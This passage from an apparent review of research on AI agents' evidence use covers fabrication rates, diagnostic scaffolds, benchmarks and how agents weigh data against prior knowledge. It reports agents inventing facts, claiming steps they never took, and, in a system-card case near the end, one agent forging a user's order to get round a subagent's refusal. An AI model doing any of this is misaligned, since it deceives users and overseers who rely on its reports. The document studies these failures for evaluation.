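An agent that hasn't found the evidence may make some up. Sakib and colleagues report fabricated facts in 12.6% of transcripts. Their program extracted names, numbers, web addresses and similar details from each agent's reasoning, and counted a detail as fabricated if it appeared in neither the pages the agent had opened nor the official facts of the case.

This method can mistake a correct sum for an invention, such as when an agent adds up three orders and reports the total. It also passes a guessed detail that happens to be in the official facts, even if the agent never opened the page.

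The 12.6% figure is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The main text refers to 2,424 transcripts, but the numbers in an appendix add up to 2,240. The 24 rates for sessions without hints average about 20%, and GPT-5.1's rate in the shop was 32%. The overall figure can be right only if the rate in the other sessions was about 8%. Hints may well reduce fabrication by leading agents to real evidence, but the paper doesn't report a separate rate for sessions with hints.

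Even a rate near the lower figure would matter to someone who relies on the agent's report. If an agent writes that a customer "ordered 14 times in 30 days", a reader will assume that the agent opened the order history.

### Choosing questions and tests for a diagnosis

In medicine, gathering information costs money and can harm the patient, so a good diagnostician has to be selective. Microsoft built a test of this selectivity and a system, MAI-DxO, to take it. The 2025 preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues) described both, and *Science* published the study in October 2026.

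The test uses 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The diagnostician, a person or an AI system, begins with two or three sentences about the patient. One case begins with a 52-year-old man in hospital in Argentina who has fever, breathing failure, cloudy areas on a lung scan and an unusually high proportion of red blood cells. The diagnostician can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a single final diagnosis.

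A second model, o4-mini, has the full case file and acts as a gatekeeper. It gives a finding only when the diagnostician requests it, and refuses requests that are too vague, such as "blood work" instead of a complete blood count. In early trials, the gatekeeper replied "Not Available" to requests for tests that weren't in the published case. This revealed which lines of inquiry were wrong, so the team had it invent plausible results instead. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possible problems and found none that leaked the diagnosis.

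Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that in the published study, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of these cases correctly, while general physicians with access to reference materials diagnosed 36% correctly. On more typical cases from emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, adds that physicians without references scored 22% on the hard cases, so textbooks and web searches helped them considerably.

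### The model's share and the scaffold's

MAI-DxO is a scaffold that can run on different companies' models. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes it as a simulated panel of clinical experts. In the 2025 version, a single model played all five members of the panel:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
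- Dr. Test-Chooser selects up to three tests that best distinguish between the leading diagnoses.
- Dr. Challenger looks for contrary evidence and proposes tests that could rule out the favourite.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

The first two roles together approximate the detective's calculation by listing the probability of each diagnosis and looking for the test that best separates the diagnoses. Dr. Stewardship adds the cost of tests, which the formula leaves out. The scaffold required the system to keep the list, argue against the leading diagnosis and consider prices, but the model had to supply the diagnoses and probabilities and choose the tests.

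The preprint's results help separate the two contributions. "Alone" means the model received only short instructions on how to ask questions, order tests and give a diagnosis.

| Diagnostician | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, cheaper version | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

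Replacing GPT-4o with o3 raised accuracy by 29 points. Adding the scaffold to o3 raised it by at most 7 more, so most of the gain came from the model. The scaffold had a much larger effect on cost. With it, o3 could reach about the same accuracy while spending 69% less. Without it, o3 found the information it needed but also ordered a lot of unnecessary information.

Nori and colleagues report that the scaffold raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several companies. Weaker models gained more than stronger ones. Some of the improvement came from combining several of a model's responses, which can raise accuracy even if the model doesn't choose better questions.

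Press reports on the *Science* study suggest a similar division. Сизов's Ukrainian report, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (2026), attributes much of the improvement to stronger underlying models and says the system did best with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *DxO* (2026), from the French site Begeek, says the scaffold brought only limited gains on emergency cases. The 80% to 47% lead on those cases is therefore probably due more to the model than to the panel.

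The comparison with physicians has a clear weakness. Сизов and 박 both point out that the physicians were generalists working alone, whereas hospitals usually give such difficult cases to specialists or teams.

The models may also have seen some of the cases in training. Nori and colleagues held out the 56 most recent cases as a separate test, partly because many had appeared after the tested models' training data ended. GPT-5.5 is newer, so this precaution probably protects less against memorisation. A model that recognised a case could ask good questions because it already knew the answer. It would then score well for searching even though it had very little uncertainty to reduce.

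The research leaders told Reuters that the system keeps updating its hypotheses and plans as results arrive. The accuracy figures are consistent with this but don't prove it. Researchers could test it directly by giving the system a different test result halfway through a case and seeing whether its next order changed. Microsoft and the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston have begun a study with real patients, which will at least avoid the invented test results and the published answers.

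### Games without instructions

Unlike a doctor, who knows in advance which tests exist, a player of the ARC-AGI-3 games gets no instructions and has to discover even the goal and what each action does. Every move is therefore also an experiment. If a player has two theories about what a button does, pressing it is informative only when the theories predict different results.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that people could solve all of the environments, while frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, in a run that ARC Prize verified. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's results as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

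Scores on the standard setup also rose, from under 1% to about 70% in eight months, so most of the progress since March can't come from the adapted setup. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, so the improvement isn't limited to one company. Recent models can evidently explore an unfamiliar environment and learn enough from it to succeed, which no leading model could do reliably at the start of the year.

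The difference of almost 30 points between the setups shows how much a score can depend on the software around the model. If the adapted setup only preserved the model's notes from earlier moves, the difference would suggest that the model had explored well but lost track of what it had learned. If the setup also advised the model to try each action once and record the result, people would have supplied part of the strategy, as they did in MAI-DxO. To tell these apart, a tester would have to add one feature at a time and count how many moves the model needed to work out each rule.

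The standard score is more useful for comparing models because they all run under the same conditions. The adapted score is better evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do with suitable support. Someone who plans to use the model with different software can't assume it will match either score.

### Asking the right question

Sometimes the user has the missing information, and the model has to ask for it. Li, Kim and Wang (2025) tested this in *QuestBench* with problems that each lack one necessary fact. The model has to choose, from a list of questions, the one whose answer would make the problem solvable.

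Suppose a problem asks for the total cost of three pens at £2 each and two notebooks, but doesn't give the price of a notebook. A model needs to ask for that price, and asking how many pens the shop has in stock wouldn't help. Leading models of the time did well at choosing the right question in school mathematics problems like this one, but scored only 40% to 50% on problems in logic and planning. They often chose the wrong question even when they could solve the same problem with the missing fact included.

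Solving a problem and finding the gap in it are therefore partly separate abilities. In the mathematics example, the gap is easy to see because a price is missing from a short calculation. In a logic problem, the model may have to work out which of many unknown facts would complete a chain of deductions to the conclusion. *QuestBench* also gives the model a list of questions to choose from. A user who leaves something out of a request provides no list, so the model has to notice the gap and think of the question itself. The tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do considerably better.

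### Deciding when to get help

A model has to judge whether it needs help before it searches or asks. It wastes time if it searches for something it already knows, and it will probably be wrong if it answers a question it can't handle. *Nudgeability* (Saxena and Upadhyay, 2026) studied this choice in nine open-weight reasoning models from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families.

The researchers gave each model about 1,000 questions from each of two collections. The first, StrategyQA, consists of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, and the model could ask for a web search. For the second, MuSiQue, the prompt already included the relevant passages, and the model could ask a tool to pick out the most useful one. They recorded whether the model answered or called the tool, but never ran the tool. They also had each model answer every question without a tool, to find out which ones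 it could get right.

They then took the reasoning a model had written with the tool available and added a sentence at the end. It was either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". The model could go on reasoning, and even reject the sentence, before it chose. Two measures summarise the effect:

Sensitivity = share delegated after doubt − share delegated after confidence

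Well-targeted share = changes of action that suited the model's ability / all changes of action

A change suits the model's ability if the model switches to the tool on a question it got wrong without help, or to answering directly on a question it got right without help.

The models delegated more often when the added sentence expressed doubt than when it expressed confidence. This was true in every combination of model and collection, and the median difference across the 18 combinations was 20.6 percentage points. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, two larger models that the researchers accessed through company services, the difference was between 53 and 70 points. The direction of the effect stayed the same when the researchers repeated part of the experiment with random sampling.

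But the models mostly didn't change their actions on the right questions. The median well-targeted share was 42%, and the median advantage over choosing questions at random was only 2 percentage points.

A share of 42% could be good or bad, depending on how many questions the model can answer, so it needs to be compared with random choice. Suppose a model can answer 70 of 100 questions, and doubt makes it delegate 20 that it would otherwise have answered itself. If it picked those 20 at random from all 100, it could have answered about 14 of them, and only about 6 of the changes, or 30%, would be well targeted. A model that could tell which questions were too hard for it would pick mainly from the 30 it can't answer.

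The experiment supports a narrower claim than the paper's subtitle, which says that reasoning models follow confidence signals "Without Tracking Their Own Competence". The researchers wrote the sentences, which carried no information about the particular question, so the results show how models react to a statement of doubt, not how well they form doubts of their own. A model might judge its ability quite well when it isn't given such a sentence. A model that followed the sentence every time would necessarily score no better than chance on targeting, whatever it knew about itself.

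The models had room to reject the sentence, however, since they could keep reasoning after it. If they could reliably tell which questions they were able to answer, they should have rejected the doubt more often on easy questions than on hard ones, but the difference was small. The measure of ability is also rough because it rests on one attempt per question. A model may get a question right once and wrong the next time, and the resulting measurement errors would make good targeting look worse than it is.

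The effect was strong, but in the blackmail experiments by Macar and colleagues, models often ignored sentences that the researchers had inserted into their reasoning. The sentence's position and subject may explain the difference. Saxena and Upadhyay put theirs at the end of the reasoning, just before the model had to choose, and it bore directly on that choice.

The two collections also offer different kinds of help. A web search can supply a fact the model doesn't have. On MuSiQue, the tool could only return a passage that was already in the prompt. A model that delegated out of doubt might catch something it had overlooked, but it couldn't get new evidence.

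## Do conclusions follow the evidence the model has found?

An agent can open the right page, read the decisive record and still draw the wrong conclusion. Researchers study this last step separately by giving the model the evidence, or by looking at sessions in which it has already found the evidence, and checking what it concludes. One of the simplest tests uses music.

### One inference from the answer

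In *Derivation Depth Exposes Reasoning Failures in Tool-Augmented Music Analysis*, Rajesh, Sethuraman and colleagues (2026) tested five models that accept sound as well as text. The team gave each model a report that looked like a music-analysis tool's output but was filled in from the known score. They kept the musical facts the same but varied how many inferences it took to get from the report to the answer, which they call derivation depth. One question was whether a piece moves to a major or a minor key.

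| Depth | What the report gives | What the model must still infer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The new key is major | Nothing |
| 1 | The old key and the new one, D major | D major is a major key |
| 2 | The old key and the chord that leads into the new one | Which key the chord leads to, and whether it is major or minor |
| 3 | The notes of that chord | The same, after working out which chord the notes form |

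The pieces came in pairs, one moving to a major key and the other to a minor key, and a model scored only if it got both right. Random guessing would therefore score 25%, and a model that always gave the same answer would score zero.

At depth 0, all five models scored 100%. At depth 1, which adds one elementary step, the three open models (Qwen2.5-Omni, Music Flamingo and Audio Flamingo 3) scored between 57% and 81%. All three were always right when asked directly whether a named key was major or minor, so they had the knowledge they needed. They scored 26% or less at depth 2 and zero at depth 3. Zero is too low for guessing, so they probably favoured one answer or declined to give one.

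Of Google's two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 15% at depth 2 and the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 86%, which fell only to 82% at depth 3. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly knew the separate facts that depth 2 requires, and it scored 92% when the researchers put the musical rule in the prompt, so it could make the inference but usually didn't without being given the rule. Rajesh and colleagues point out that Gemini 3.6 Flash reasons internally before it answers. That may explain its lead, but the two models differ in other ways too, and the researchers didn't test the newer one with its reasoning turned off.

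Inside Qwen2.5-Omni, no layer reliably contained the right answer to the question about keys. When the question was whether a piece's opening section returns at the end, the right answer was readable in a middle layer for 93% of the pieces but faded before the output. A model can therefore miss a conclusion either because it never forms it or because it loses it before the output.

All five models also followed the report when its conclusion was false, even when they were given the audio. But from the sound alone, none of them got more than 17% of the pairs right on the question about keys, so they had little basis for disagreeing. They had more basis in a test on real guitar recordings, where the open models could name the key from the sound alone in 50% to 62% of the recordings. Yet when the report gave a wrong key, Audio Flamingo 3 adopted it 33% of the time and Music Flamingo every time.

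A model can fail even to copy a fact it has found. In one case from Lin and colleagues, a GPT agent had to submit a filtered bibliography. It had read every record it needed, including one that gave the bibliography's identifier as "cites_filtered_v3", but it submitted "cset_filtered_61".

### When the model and its tool disagree

The music models deferred to the tool too readily, but models that run code during mathematics problems often do the opposite. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. One problem asked for the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve y = ½x² − 9. Writing u for x², the squared distance is

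u + (u/2 − 9)² = u²/4 − 8u + 81

which is smallest at u = 16, where it equals 17. The model's program returned 17. The model's own reasoning had given 18, and it answered 18.

Xu and colleagues had a language model check more than 32,000 cases for contradictions between the tested model's reasoning and its tool's result. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong answers involved such a contradiction, and in over half of those the tested model kept to its own reasoning. For every model and set of problems, at least 15% of the errors came from ignoring a correct result. These percentages cover only wrong answers, so they don't show how often models ignore their tools overall.

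A false tool report can also lead a model to reject what it had correctly seen. In *ToolGate* (2026), agents viewed photographs in which an object was certainly present and received a false report that a detector had found nothing. The probability they assigned to the object being visible fell from nearly 1 to 0.14. Instructing them to distrust reports that contradicted the picture raised it only to 0.46.

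A general instruction to trust tools more, or less, would therefore fix one error and worsen the other. Xu and colleagues instead used the model's confidence in the program it had just written, measured by the probabilities it gave to the program's tokens. They told the model to accept the program's result when confidence was high and to reconsider it when confidence was low. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points, so the models had some information about when their programs were reliable but weren't using it.

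### Labelling every step of a scientific agent

These tests involve a single result and a short answer, but in a scientific investigation an agent may collect dozens of results and has to connect each one to the ideas it is considering. Ríos-García and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks had a known procedure, such as simulating a material or operating an atomic force microscope. Others required the agent to infer something hidden, such as the structure of a molecule, the ions in a solution or the layout of an electrical circuit. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each run with two simple scaffolds.

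Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in a balanced sample of the transcripts. It first marked each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement, update and commitment to an answer, with a supporting quotation. In a second pass, it drew links between them, for example from a test to the evidence it produced, or from evidence to a hypothesis it contradicted. The researchers searched the resulting diagrams for patterns, and counted evidence as ignored if no link led from it to anything later.

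The headline results are that agents ignored evidence in 68% of transcripts and that a refutation led to a revised belief in only 26%. Only 7% of transcripts brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis. The models differed a good deal:

| Pattern found in the transcript | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one result left unused | 81% | 77% | 35% |
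| Evidence led to a revised hypothesis | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| A contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| No hypothesis revised at any point | 57% | 78% | 82% |

(Another passage in the paper's appendix gives 88% for unused results in both Claude and GPT-4o, but the figures above fit the headline better.)

One Claude agent was trying to identify a molecule and suspected an isopropyl ester. It simulated that compound's spectrum and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real sample had three. It wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but then submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer, on the grounds that simulations can be wrong. Another retrieved a list of 20 candidate structures, including the right one, then guessed structures without consulting it.

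The 68% figure is easy to misread, because a transcript counts if it contains a single unused result. Suppose an agent collects 20 results and uses each with a probability of 95%. The chance that it leaves at least one unused is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

An agent that used nearly all its evidence could therefore produce a similar headline figure. This may also be why Claude did worse than GPT-OSS-120B on this measure, since it called more tools and so had more results to leave unused. The rate was higher on tasks with a known procedure (82%) than on those that required inference (60%), perhaps because routine steps produce many messages that the agent doesn't need again.

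The labelling probably inflated the figure too. Claude was told to leave out any link it was unsure of, and it saw only 20 messages at a time, so it could miss that the agent used a result much later. The human experts who agreed with its labels seem to have judged only the labels it had made, so their check was a weak test for missing links, which the measure of ignored evidence depends on.

The 26% figure is hard to interpret because an agent has nothing to revise if its first hypothesis is right or its tests never contradict it. Unresolved contradictions are better evidence of a fault, and they appeared in about a quarter of the Claude and GPT-4o transcripts. That is still a serious rate for systems meant to do science, though well below the failure rate that the 26% figure implies.

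The study doesn't compare the models with people, though *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that people without training also fail to ask what the evidence would look like if they were wrong. The models are also dated. GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model, and the other two are from 2025. But *Into the Unknown* (October 2026) lists accepting results despite contradictory evidence among the recurring faults of newer agents on open research problems.

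Ríos-García and colleagues also tried to help the agents by starting them partway through an earlier run. On tasks with a known procedure, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to help. When identifying molecules and ions, agents benefited only if they were given nearly the whole solution. When they were given nearly all of a failed run instead, they succeeded at most 12% of the time, which suggests that they stuck with its mistaken conclusions. In the ion task, the replayed steps also used up some of a limited sample, which may have contributed to the failures.

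### Changing the evidence in biology questions

Zhang and Li tested whether results influence an agent's answer. They left the data intact, withdrew it or reversed it, as in the refund example, and ran the same agents on each version.

Zhang and Li took their main questions from BAISBench, a set of 193 multiple-choice questions based on published studies that measured gene activity in individual cells. For 22 of these, a single statistic calculated from the supplied data could determine the answer. The data didn't support the official answer to four of the 22, which left 18. Zhang and Li tested three Claude models, two GPT-5.6 models and Biomni, a biomedical agent running on Claude Sonnet 5. The agents could run code but couldn't access the web. In another condition, they received the question and some background but no data.

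The resulting measure, evidence-grounded accuracy, gives credit for a correct answer only if the same agent also responds properly to both kinds of changed evidence:

Evidence-grounded accuracy = Pr[A and B and C]

- A: the answer on the original data is correct.
- B: on the withdrawn data, the answer changes or the agent reports that the data don't support an answer.
- C: on the reversed data, the agent gives the answer that those data support.

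| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni (Claude Sonnet 5) | 100% | Not tested | 67% | 39% |

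On average, the three Claude models were 95% accurate with the data and 83% accurate without it, so the data added only 12 points. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. Chance variation between runs can't explain the gap, because irrelevant edits changed the answers no more often than rerunning the agent did.

Haiku, the least accurate model, had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Part of its lead came from changing its answer when data was withdrawn without reporting that anything was missing. When the measure also required such a report, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

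### The missing marker gene

One question was which gene researchers used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The options were PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. For each gene, Zhang and Li compared its average activity in endothelial cells with its average in all other cells. PECAM1 had the largest difference, which matches the official answer.

The withdrawn version of the data omitted PECAM1. The reversed version swapped PECAM1's values with PAX7's in every cell, so that the data supported PAX7. Each version had 16 runs, three for each of five models and one for Biomni.

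| Runs | Original | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by Claude Haiku 4.5 | PECAM1 | PECAM1, with a report that the data don't support an answer | PAX7 |
| 2 by GPT-5.6 Terra | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PAX7 |
| The other 11 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |

All 16 runs answered correctly on the original data, but only Haiku's three runs meet all the conditions. Evidence-grounded accuracy on this question is therefore 3/16, or 19%. Claude Opus 5.5 noticed the deletion, writing that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list", but still chose PECAM1 as "the only option left".

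Zhang and Li say GPT-5.6 Terra's two runs fit a pattern of elimination and the last 11 fit a pattern of recall. Across all the questions, roughly a fifth of correct runs fit each pattern, and fewer than half were evidence-grounded.

Answering by elimination is a less serious fault than answering from recall, if it is a fault at all. Deleting PECAM1 left the other three genes in the data, where an agent could see that none of them marked endothelial cells. If one of four options must be right and the data rule out three, the data support the fourth. An agent that reasoned this way used the evidence, but it fails condition B unless it says that the data are not enough to answer the question.

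### Hiding the names of the genes

An agent may keep its old answer because it can't analyse the data, or because it already knows what the answer should be. To tell these explanations apart, Zhang and Li took ten questions about genes and replaced every gene name with a code such as G21386, using the same codes in the data, the question and the options. The numbers stayed the same, so an agent could still find the answer by analysis, but it could no longer recognise a gene such as PECAM1.

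| Claude models, ten gene questions | Real names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct with data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed data | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

The GPT-5.6 models changed similarly. With the gene names hidden, accuracy without data fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing, while accuracy with data barely changed. The agents could therefore do the analysis all along, but when they could recognise the genes, their prior knowledge often overrode what the analysis would have shown.

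This is the study's clearest evidence of why agents don't follow the data, but one comparison fits it less well. If prior knowledge holds agents back, they should follow reversed data less often on questions they can answer from memory. Instead, they followed it in 62% of runs where they had been right without data and 57% of runs where they had been wrong. Zhang and Li consider the test with hidden names more direct, which is fair because the questions differ in many other ways. They also accept that replacing a name with a code removes other clues besides the expected answer, so prior knowledge may not be the whole explanation.

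Four synthetic genetics problems, where the models could recall little that would help, give some support to the view that conclusions follow the evidence. The agents were often wrong, but their answers usually changed with the data as far as their general inconsistency allowed. On one problem, Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a difference of 1.87 when the true value was 2.40. After Zhang and Li swapped the two groups, it answered −1.87, which is exactly how the estimate should have changed, though neither answer received any marks.

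### When is it reasonable to keep the old answer?

A biologist who found PAX7 marking the cells that line blood vessels would probably suspect a mislabelled column before rewriting the textbooks. Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, sets out the calculation behind that judgement. For a familiar hypothesis and a new one,

log [P(new | data) / P(familiar | data)] = log [P(data | new) / P(data | familiar)] + log [P(new) / P(familiar)]

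The first term on the right measures how strongly the data favour the new hypothesis, and the second measures how plausible it was beforehand. To use invented numbers, suppose the biologist gives odds of 1,000 to 1 that PECAM1 is the marker, and the new file is 100 times more probable if the marker is PAX7. The odds are still 10 to 1 for PECAM1. If a second laboratory independently got the same result, they would become 10 to 1 for PAX7. The thousands of cells the file may contain don't count as independent observations, because one mislabelled column would affect all of them.

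*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the related point that a surprising result can be a good reason to lower confidence in a method or data source instead of a theory. At least one agent in Zhang and Li's study reasoned this way. Zhang and Li had moved the activity of RHO, the gene for the light-sensitive pigment in the eye's rod cells, to the cone cells in the data. Claude Sonnet 5 found RHO activity highest in cones, wrote that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated", and gave rods as its answer based on known biology. That answer is defensible, and it includes what the data showed.

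The wording of some questions also favours the old answer. The hamstring tendon question asks which marker was used to identify the cells. That is a fact about what the original researchers did, so swapping two columns in a file doesn't change it.

Zhang and Li give several reasons to doubt that agents kept the old answer after a reversal because they justifiably distrusted the data. In most of these runs, the agent never mentioned a conflict, so it did not openly decide to distrust the data. Some reversals were biologically ordinary, such as a change in which type of cell was most common, and agents followed those only slightly more often (67%, against 61% overall). Agents also doubted only the evidence that contradicted the expected answer.

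The second reply is the strongest, because a biologist would have little reason to distrust an unremarkable shift in cell numbers. The third is weaker than it sounds, because although people reasonably check surprising results more carefully than expected ones, someone who checks only the surprising ones will end up confirming too much of what they already believed. The agents were also less silent than the first reply implies, since each run had to report how far the data supported its answer. Runs that kept the old answer after a reversal claimed full support only 13% of the time, compared with 84% for runs that followed the new data.

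Hiding the names shows that prior knowledge caused much of the agents' resistance, but not whether they were right to resist. An agent that sees only G21386 has no reason to suspect a swap, so it should follow the data. With the names visible, prior knowledge would make a sensible biologist resist as well as a stubborn one.

Chauhan tested the conflict more cleanly by inventing physical worlds with slightly altered laws and asking a Claude agent to find the law from observations. The task used neutral names for the variables and didn't mention gravity or drag. In one world, gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.3 instead of 2, and the agent found the altered law in four of five runs. In one of these, it used the slow rotation of the orbit to reject the familiar exponent. In another world, air resistance grew with speed to the power 1.6, and the agent found this law in only one of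 five runs. In one of the other runs, the agent's fit gave an exponent of about 1.54, but the agent reported the familiar linear law because that law was simpler.

The linear law predicted new trajectories well enough to pass the study's test, so that choice wasn't necessarily a refusal to follow the evidence. Preferring the simpler of two laws is a reasonable mistake when they predict nearly the same thing. For the orbits, the alternatives' predictions differed more, and the agent mostly gave up the familiar law. The study had results for only 22 of 60 planned runs, and only two of those were in worlds with ordinary laws, so it can't show how much familiarity itself mattered.

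### What the answer format rewards

Multiple-choice questions give a model another reason to keep its answer. After PECAM1 disappears, an agent that must choose one of four genes should choose the one it thinks most likely, and a benchmark that still counts PECAM1 as correct gives it full marks if it picks that gene. On the withdrawn data, the Claude models earned 77% of the available credit. They reported that the data couldn't settle the question in only 35% of those runs, and in most of that 35% they still chose the official answer, since the format required a choice.

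To measure the effect, Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer".

| Claude models | Original data | Withdrawn data | Reversed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the new option | 0% | 57% | 6% |
| Credit for the old answer, without the option | 95% | 77% | 30% |
| Credit for the old answer, with the option | 97% | 31% | 21% |

So the forced choice accounted for more than half of the credit on withdrawn data. Agents also used the new option with some care, since none chose it when the data were intact. The option made less difference on reversed data, where an agent that trusted the file could still answer. Some of the remaining 31% on withdrawn data came from agents that answered by elimination, which Zhang and Li found especially on questions about marker genes.

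The scoring also discouraged agents from following reversed data. Because the benchmark kept its original key, a run that followed the edited data nearly always scored below one that ignored them. Language models acting as judges could read the analysis, but they still preferred the run that followed the data only about 11% of the time. That rose to about 82% when Zhang and Li told them that matching the official answer wasn't enough, and that the agent's own analysis had to support its answer. Ordinary benchmarks don't reverse their data, so this shows what the scores measure, not that agents lose marks in normal use for analysing their data well.

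Eighteen questions are a small basis for general claims about scientific agents. Zhang and Li built and checked each edited file by hand, ran most agents three times on each version, and hid gene names in only ten questions. Given the margin of error, the rate at which Claude Opus 5.5 followed reversed data could be anywhere from 39% to 80%, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. Two questions allow a second reasonable analysis, but excluding them only raises the share of runs that followed reversed data from 61% to 65%.

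The choice of questions also matters. They come from published work, each can be decided by one statistic, and the models could answer most of them from memory. With unpublished data on obscure genes, the models might behave more as they did in the test with hidden names. The results clearly show that a high score on the benchmark doesn't require using the data, but they are weaker evidence of how agents would behave in a laboratory.

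### Making agents record their beliefs

In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, published in July 2026, agents often had doubts but left them out of their final answers. The paper describes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, a scaffold that makes an agent record such doubts as it works. The agent registers each hypothesis with a starting probability and a reason for it. It can change the probability only by attaching a piece of evidence, and if the evidence comes from a calculation or an analysis, it must first certify that the result is trustworthy. It can declare a hypothesis supported only at a probability of 0.8 or above, and refuted only at 0.2 or below. If it can't test a hypothesis further, it shelves it and says why. The software keeps every entry, so the agent can't secretly change earlier ones.

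The researchers gave GPT-5.5 agents three problems in materials science. For each, the agents had to work out which crystal structures a particular computer model of atomic forces favors for a family of compounds, and why. In one run, the agent's confidence in an explanation based on the arrangement of electrons fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The agent replaced it with a refined version, and its confidence in that fell from 0.58 to 0.18. Its confidence in another idea rose from 0.45 to 0.83 after two tests, and that idea became part of the final rule. The agent described earlier that never recorded a change of belief had the same language model and calculation tools, but not the protocol.

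The protocol clearly changes what an agent writes down, but it is less clear whether it changes what the agent believes or why. The agent states the probabilities itself rather than calculating them from the evidence with a formula, and it also decides whether its evidence is sound. It could settle on a conclusion early and then enter numbers that lead to it, and the log would look the same as if it had followed the evidence. No hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 was overturned. The paper suggests that either the agent was confident only when it should have been or it didn't test its favourite ideas severely enough, but three runs of each version of the agent are too few to tell which. The paper compares how the agents worked with and without the protocol, but doesn't report whether the protocol led to better conclusions.

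The protocol depends on the model using it. On one of the problems, GPT-5.5 settled every hypothesis it proposed, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini left 36% of its hypotheses open on average. In one run, the older GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran its calculations, but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses.

If the log also recorded how probable each hypothesis had made the result, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends, a reader could check whether a fall from 0.50 to 0.14 matched the strength of the evidence. In *EvoSCM* (2026), the agent instead keeps an explicit model of causes and effects and revises it when an experiment contradicts its predictions. Other language models were also able to use the finished causal models, which suggests that these contain more than the original agent's account of its own thinking. Researchers could test either method with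 Zhang and Li's technique, by reversing one result partway through a run and checking whether the recorded belief moves the other way.

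## Do models describe steps they never took?

An agent's record of its beliefs is useful only if the agent describes its work truthfully, and models sometimes describe work they never did. Suppose the agent in the lighthouse session had included one of these statements in its answer:

| Fault | Statement to the user | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed action | "I phoned the harbour museum to confirm the date" | No call, and no tool that could make one |
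| Invented observation | "The archive page names the first keeper" | The agent opened the page, but it names nobody |
| Overstated result | "Several independent sources confirm 1986" | One tourist page gives that year |

### Comparing the account with the log

The scaffold keeps the log, so a false report doesn't change it. A tester can split the report into separate claims, look for a tool call behind each claimed action, and then look for each reported fact in what the tool returned. The program that found invented details in 12.6% of Sakib and colleagues' transcripts compared reported facts with tool output in this way. Overstatement, which includes exaggerated write-ups of research, takes more judgement to detect, because the action and its result are both real and the tester has to decide how much they support.

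Some developers check an agent's claims against its actions while it is working. An independent developer's page for users of Anthropic's coding agent (yurukusa, 2026) offers a program that flags reported command output when it doesn't match what ran. Another program blocks the claim that a task is done until the agent has made a tool call to verify it.

A log has gaps, though. An agent that writes "I double-checked the subtraction" may have done so in its chain of thought, with no tool call to show for it. A log also records messages without establishing that they are true. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a case in which a second agent, working under Fable 5.1, refused to post a code review without a direct order from the user. Fable 5.1 started another agent with a message that claimed to come from the user, who had supposedly written the review.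 The user had written only "post". Anyone who checked only the new agent's log would have found an apparent order from the user. (A safeguard blocked the command.)

### Code that o3 could not run

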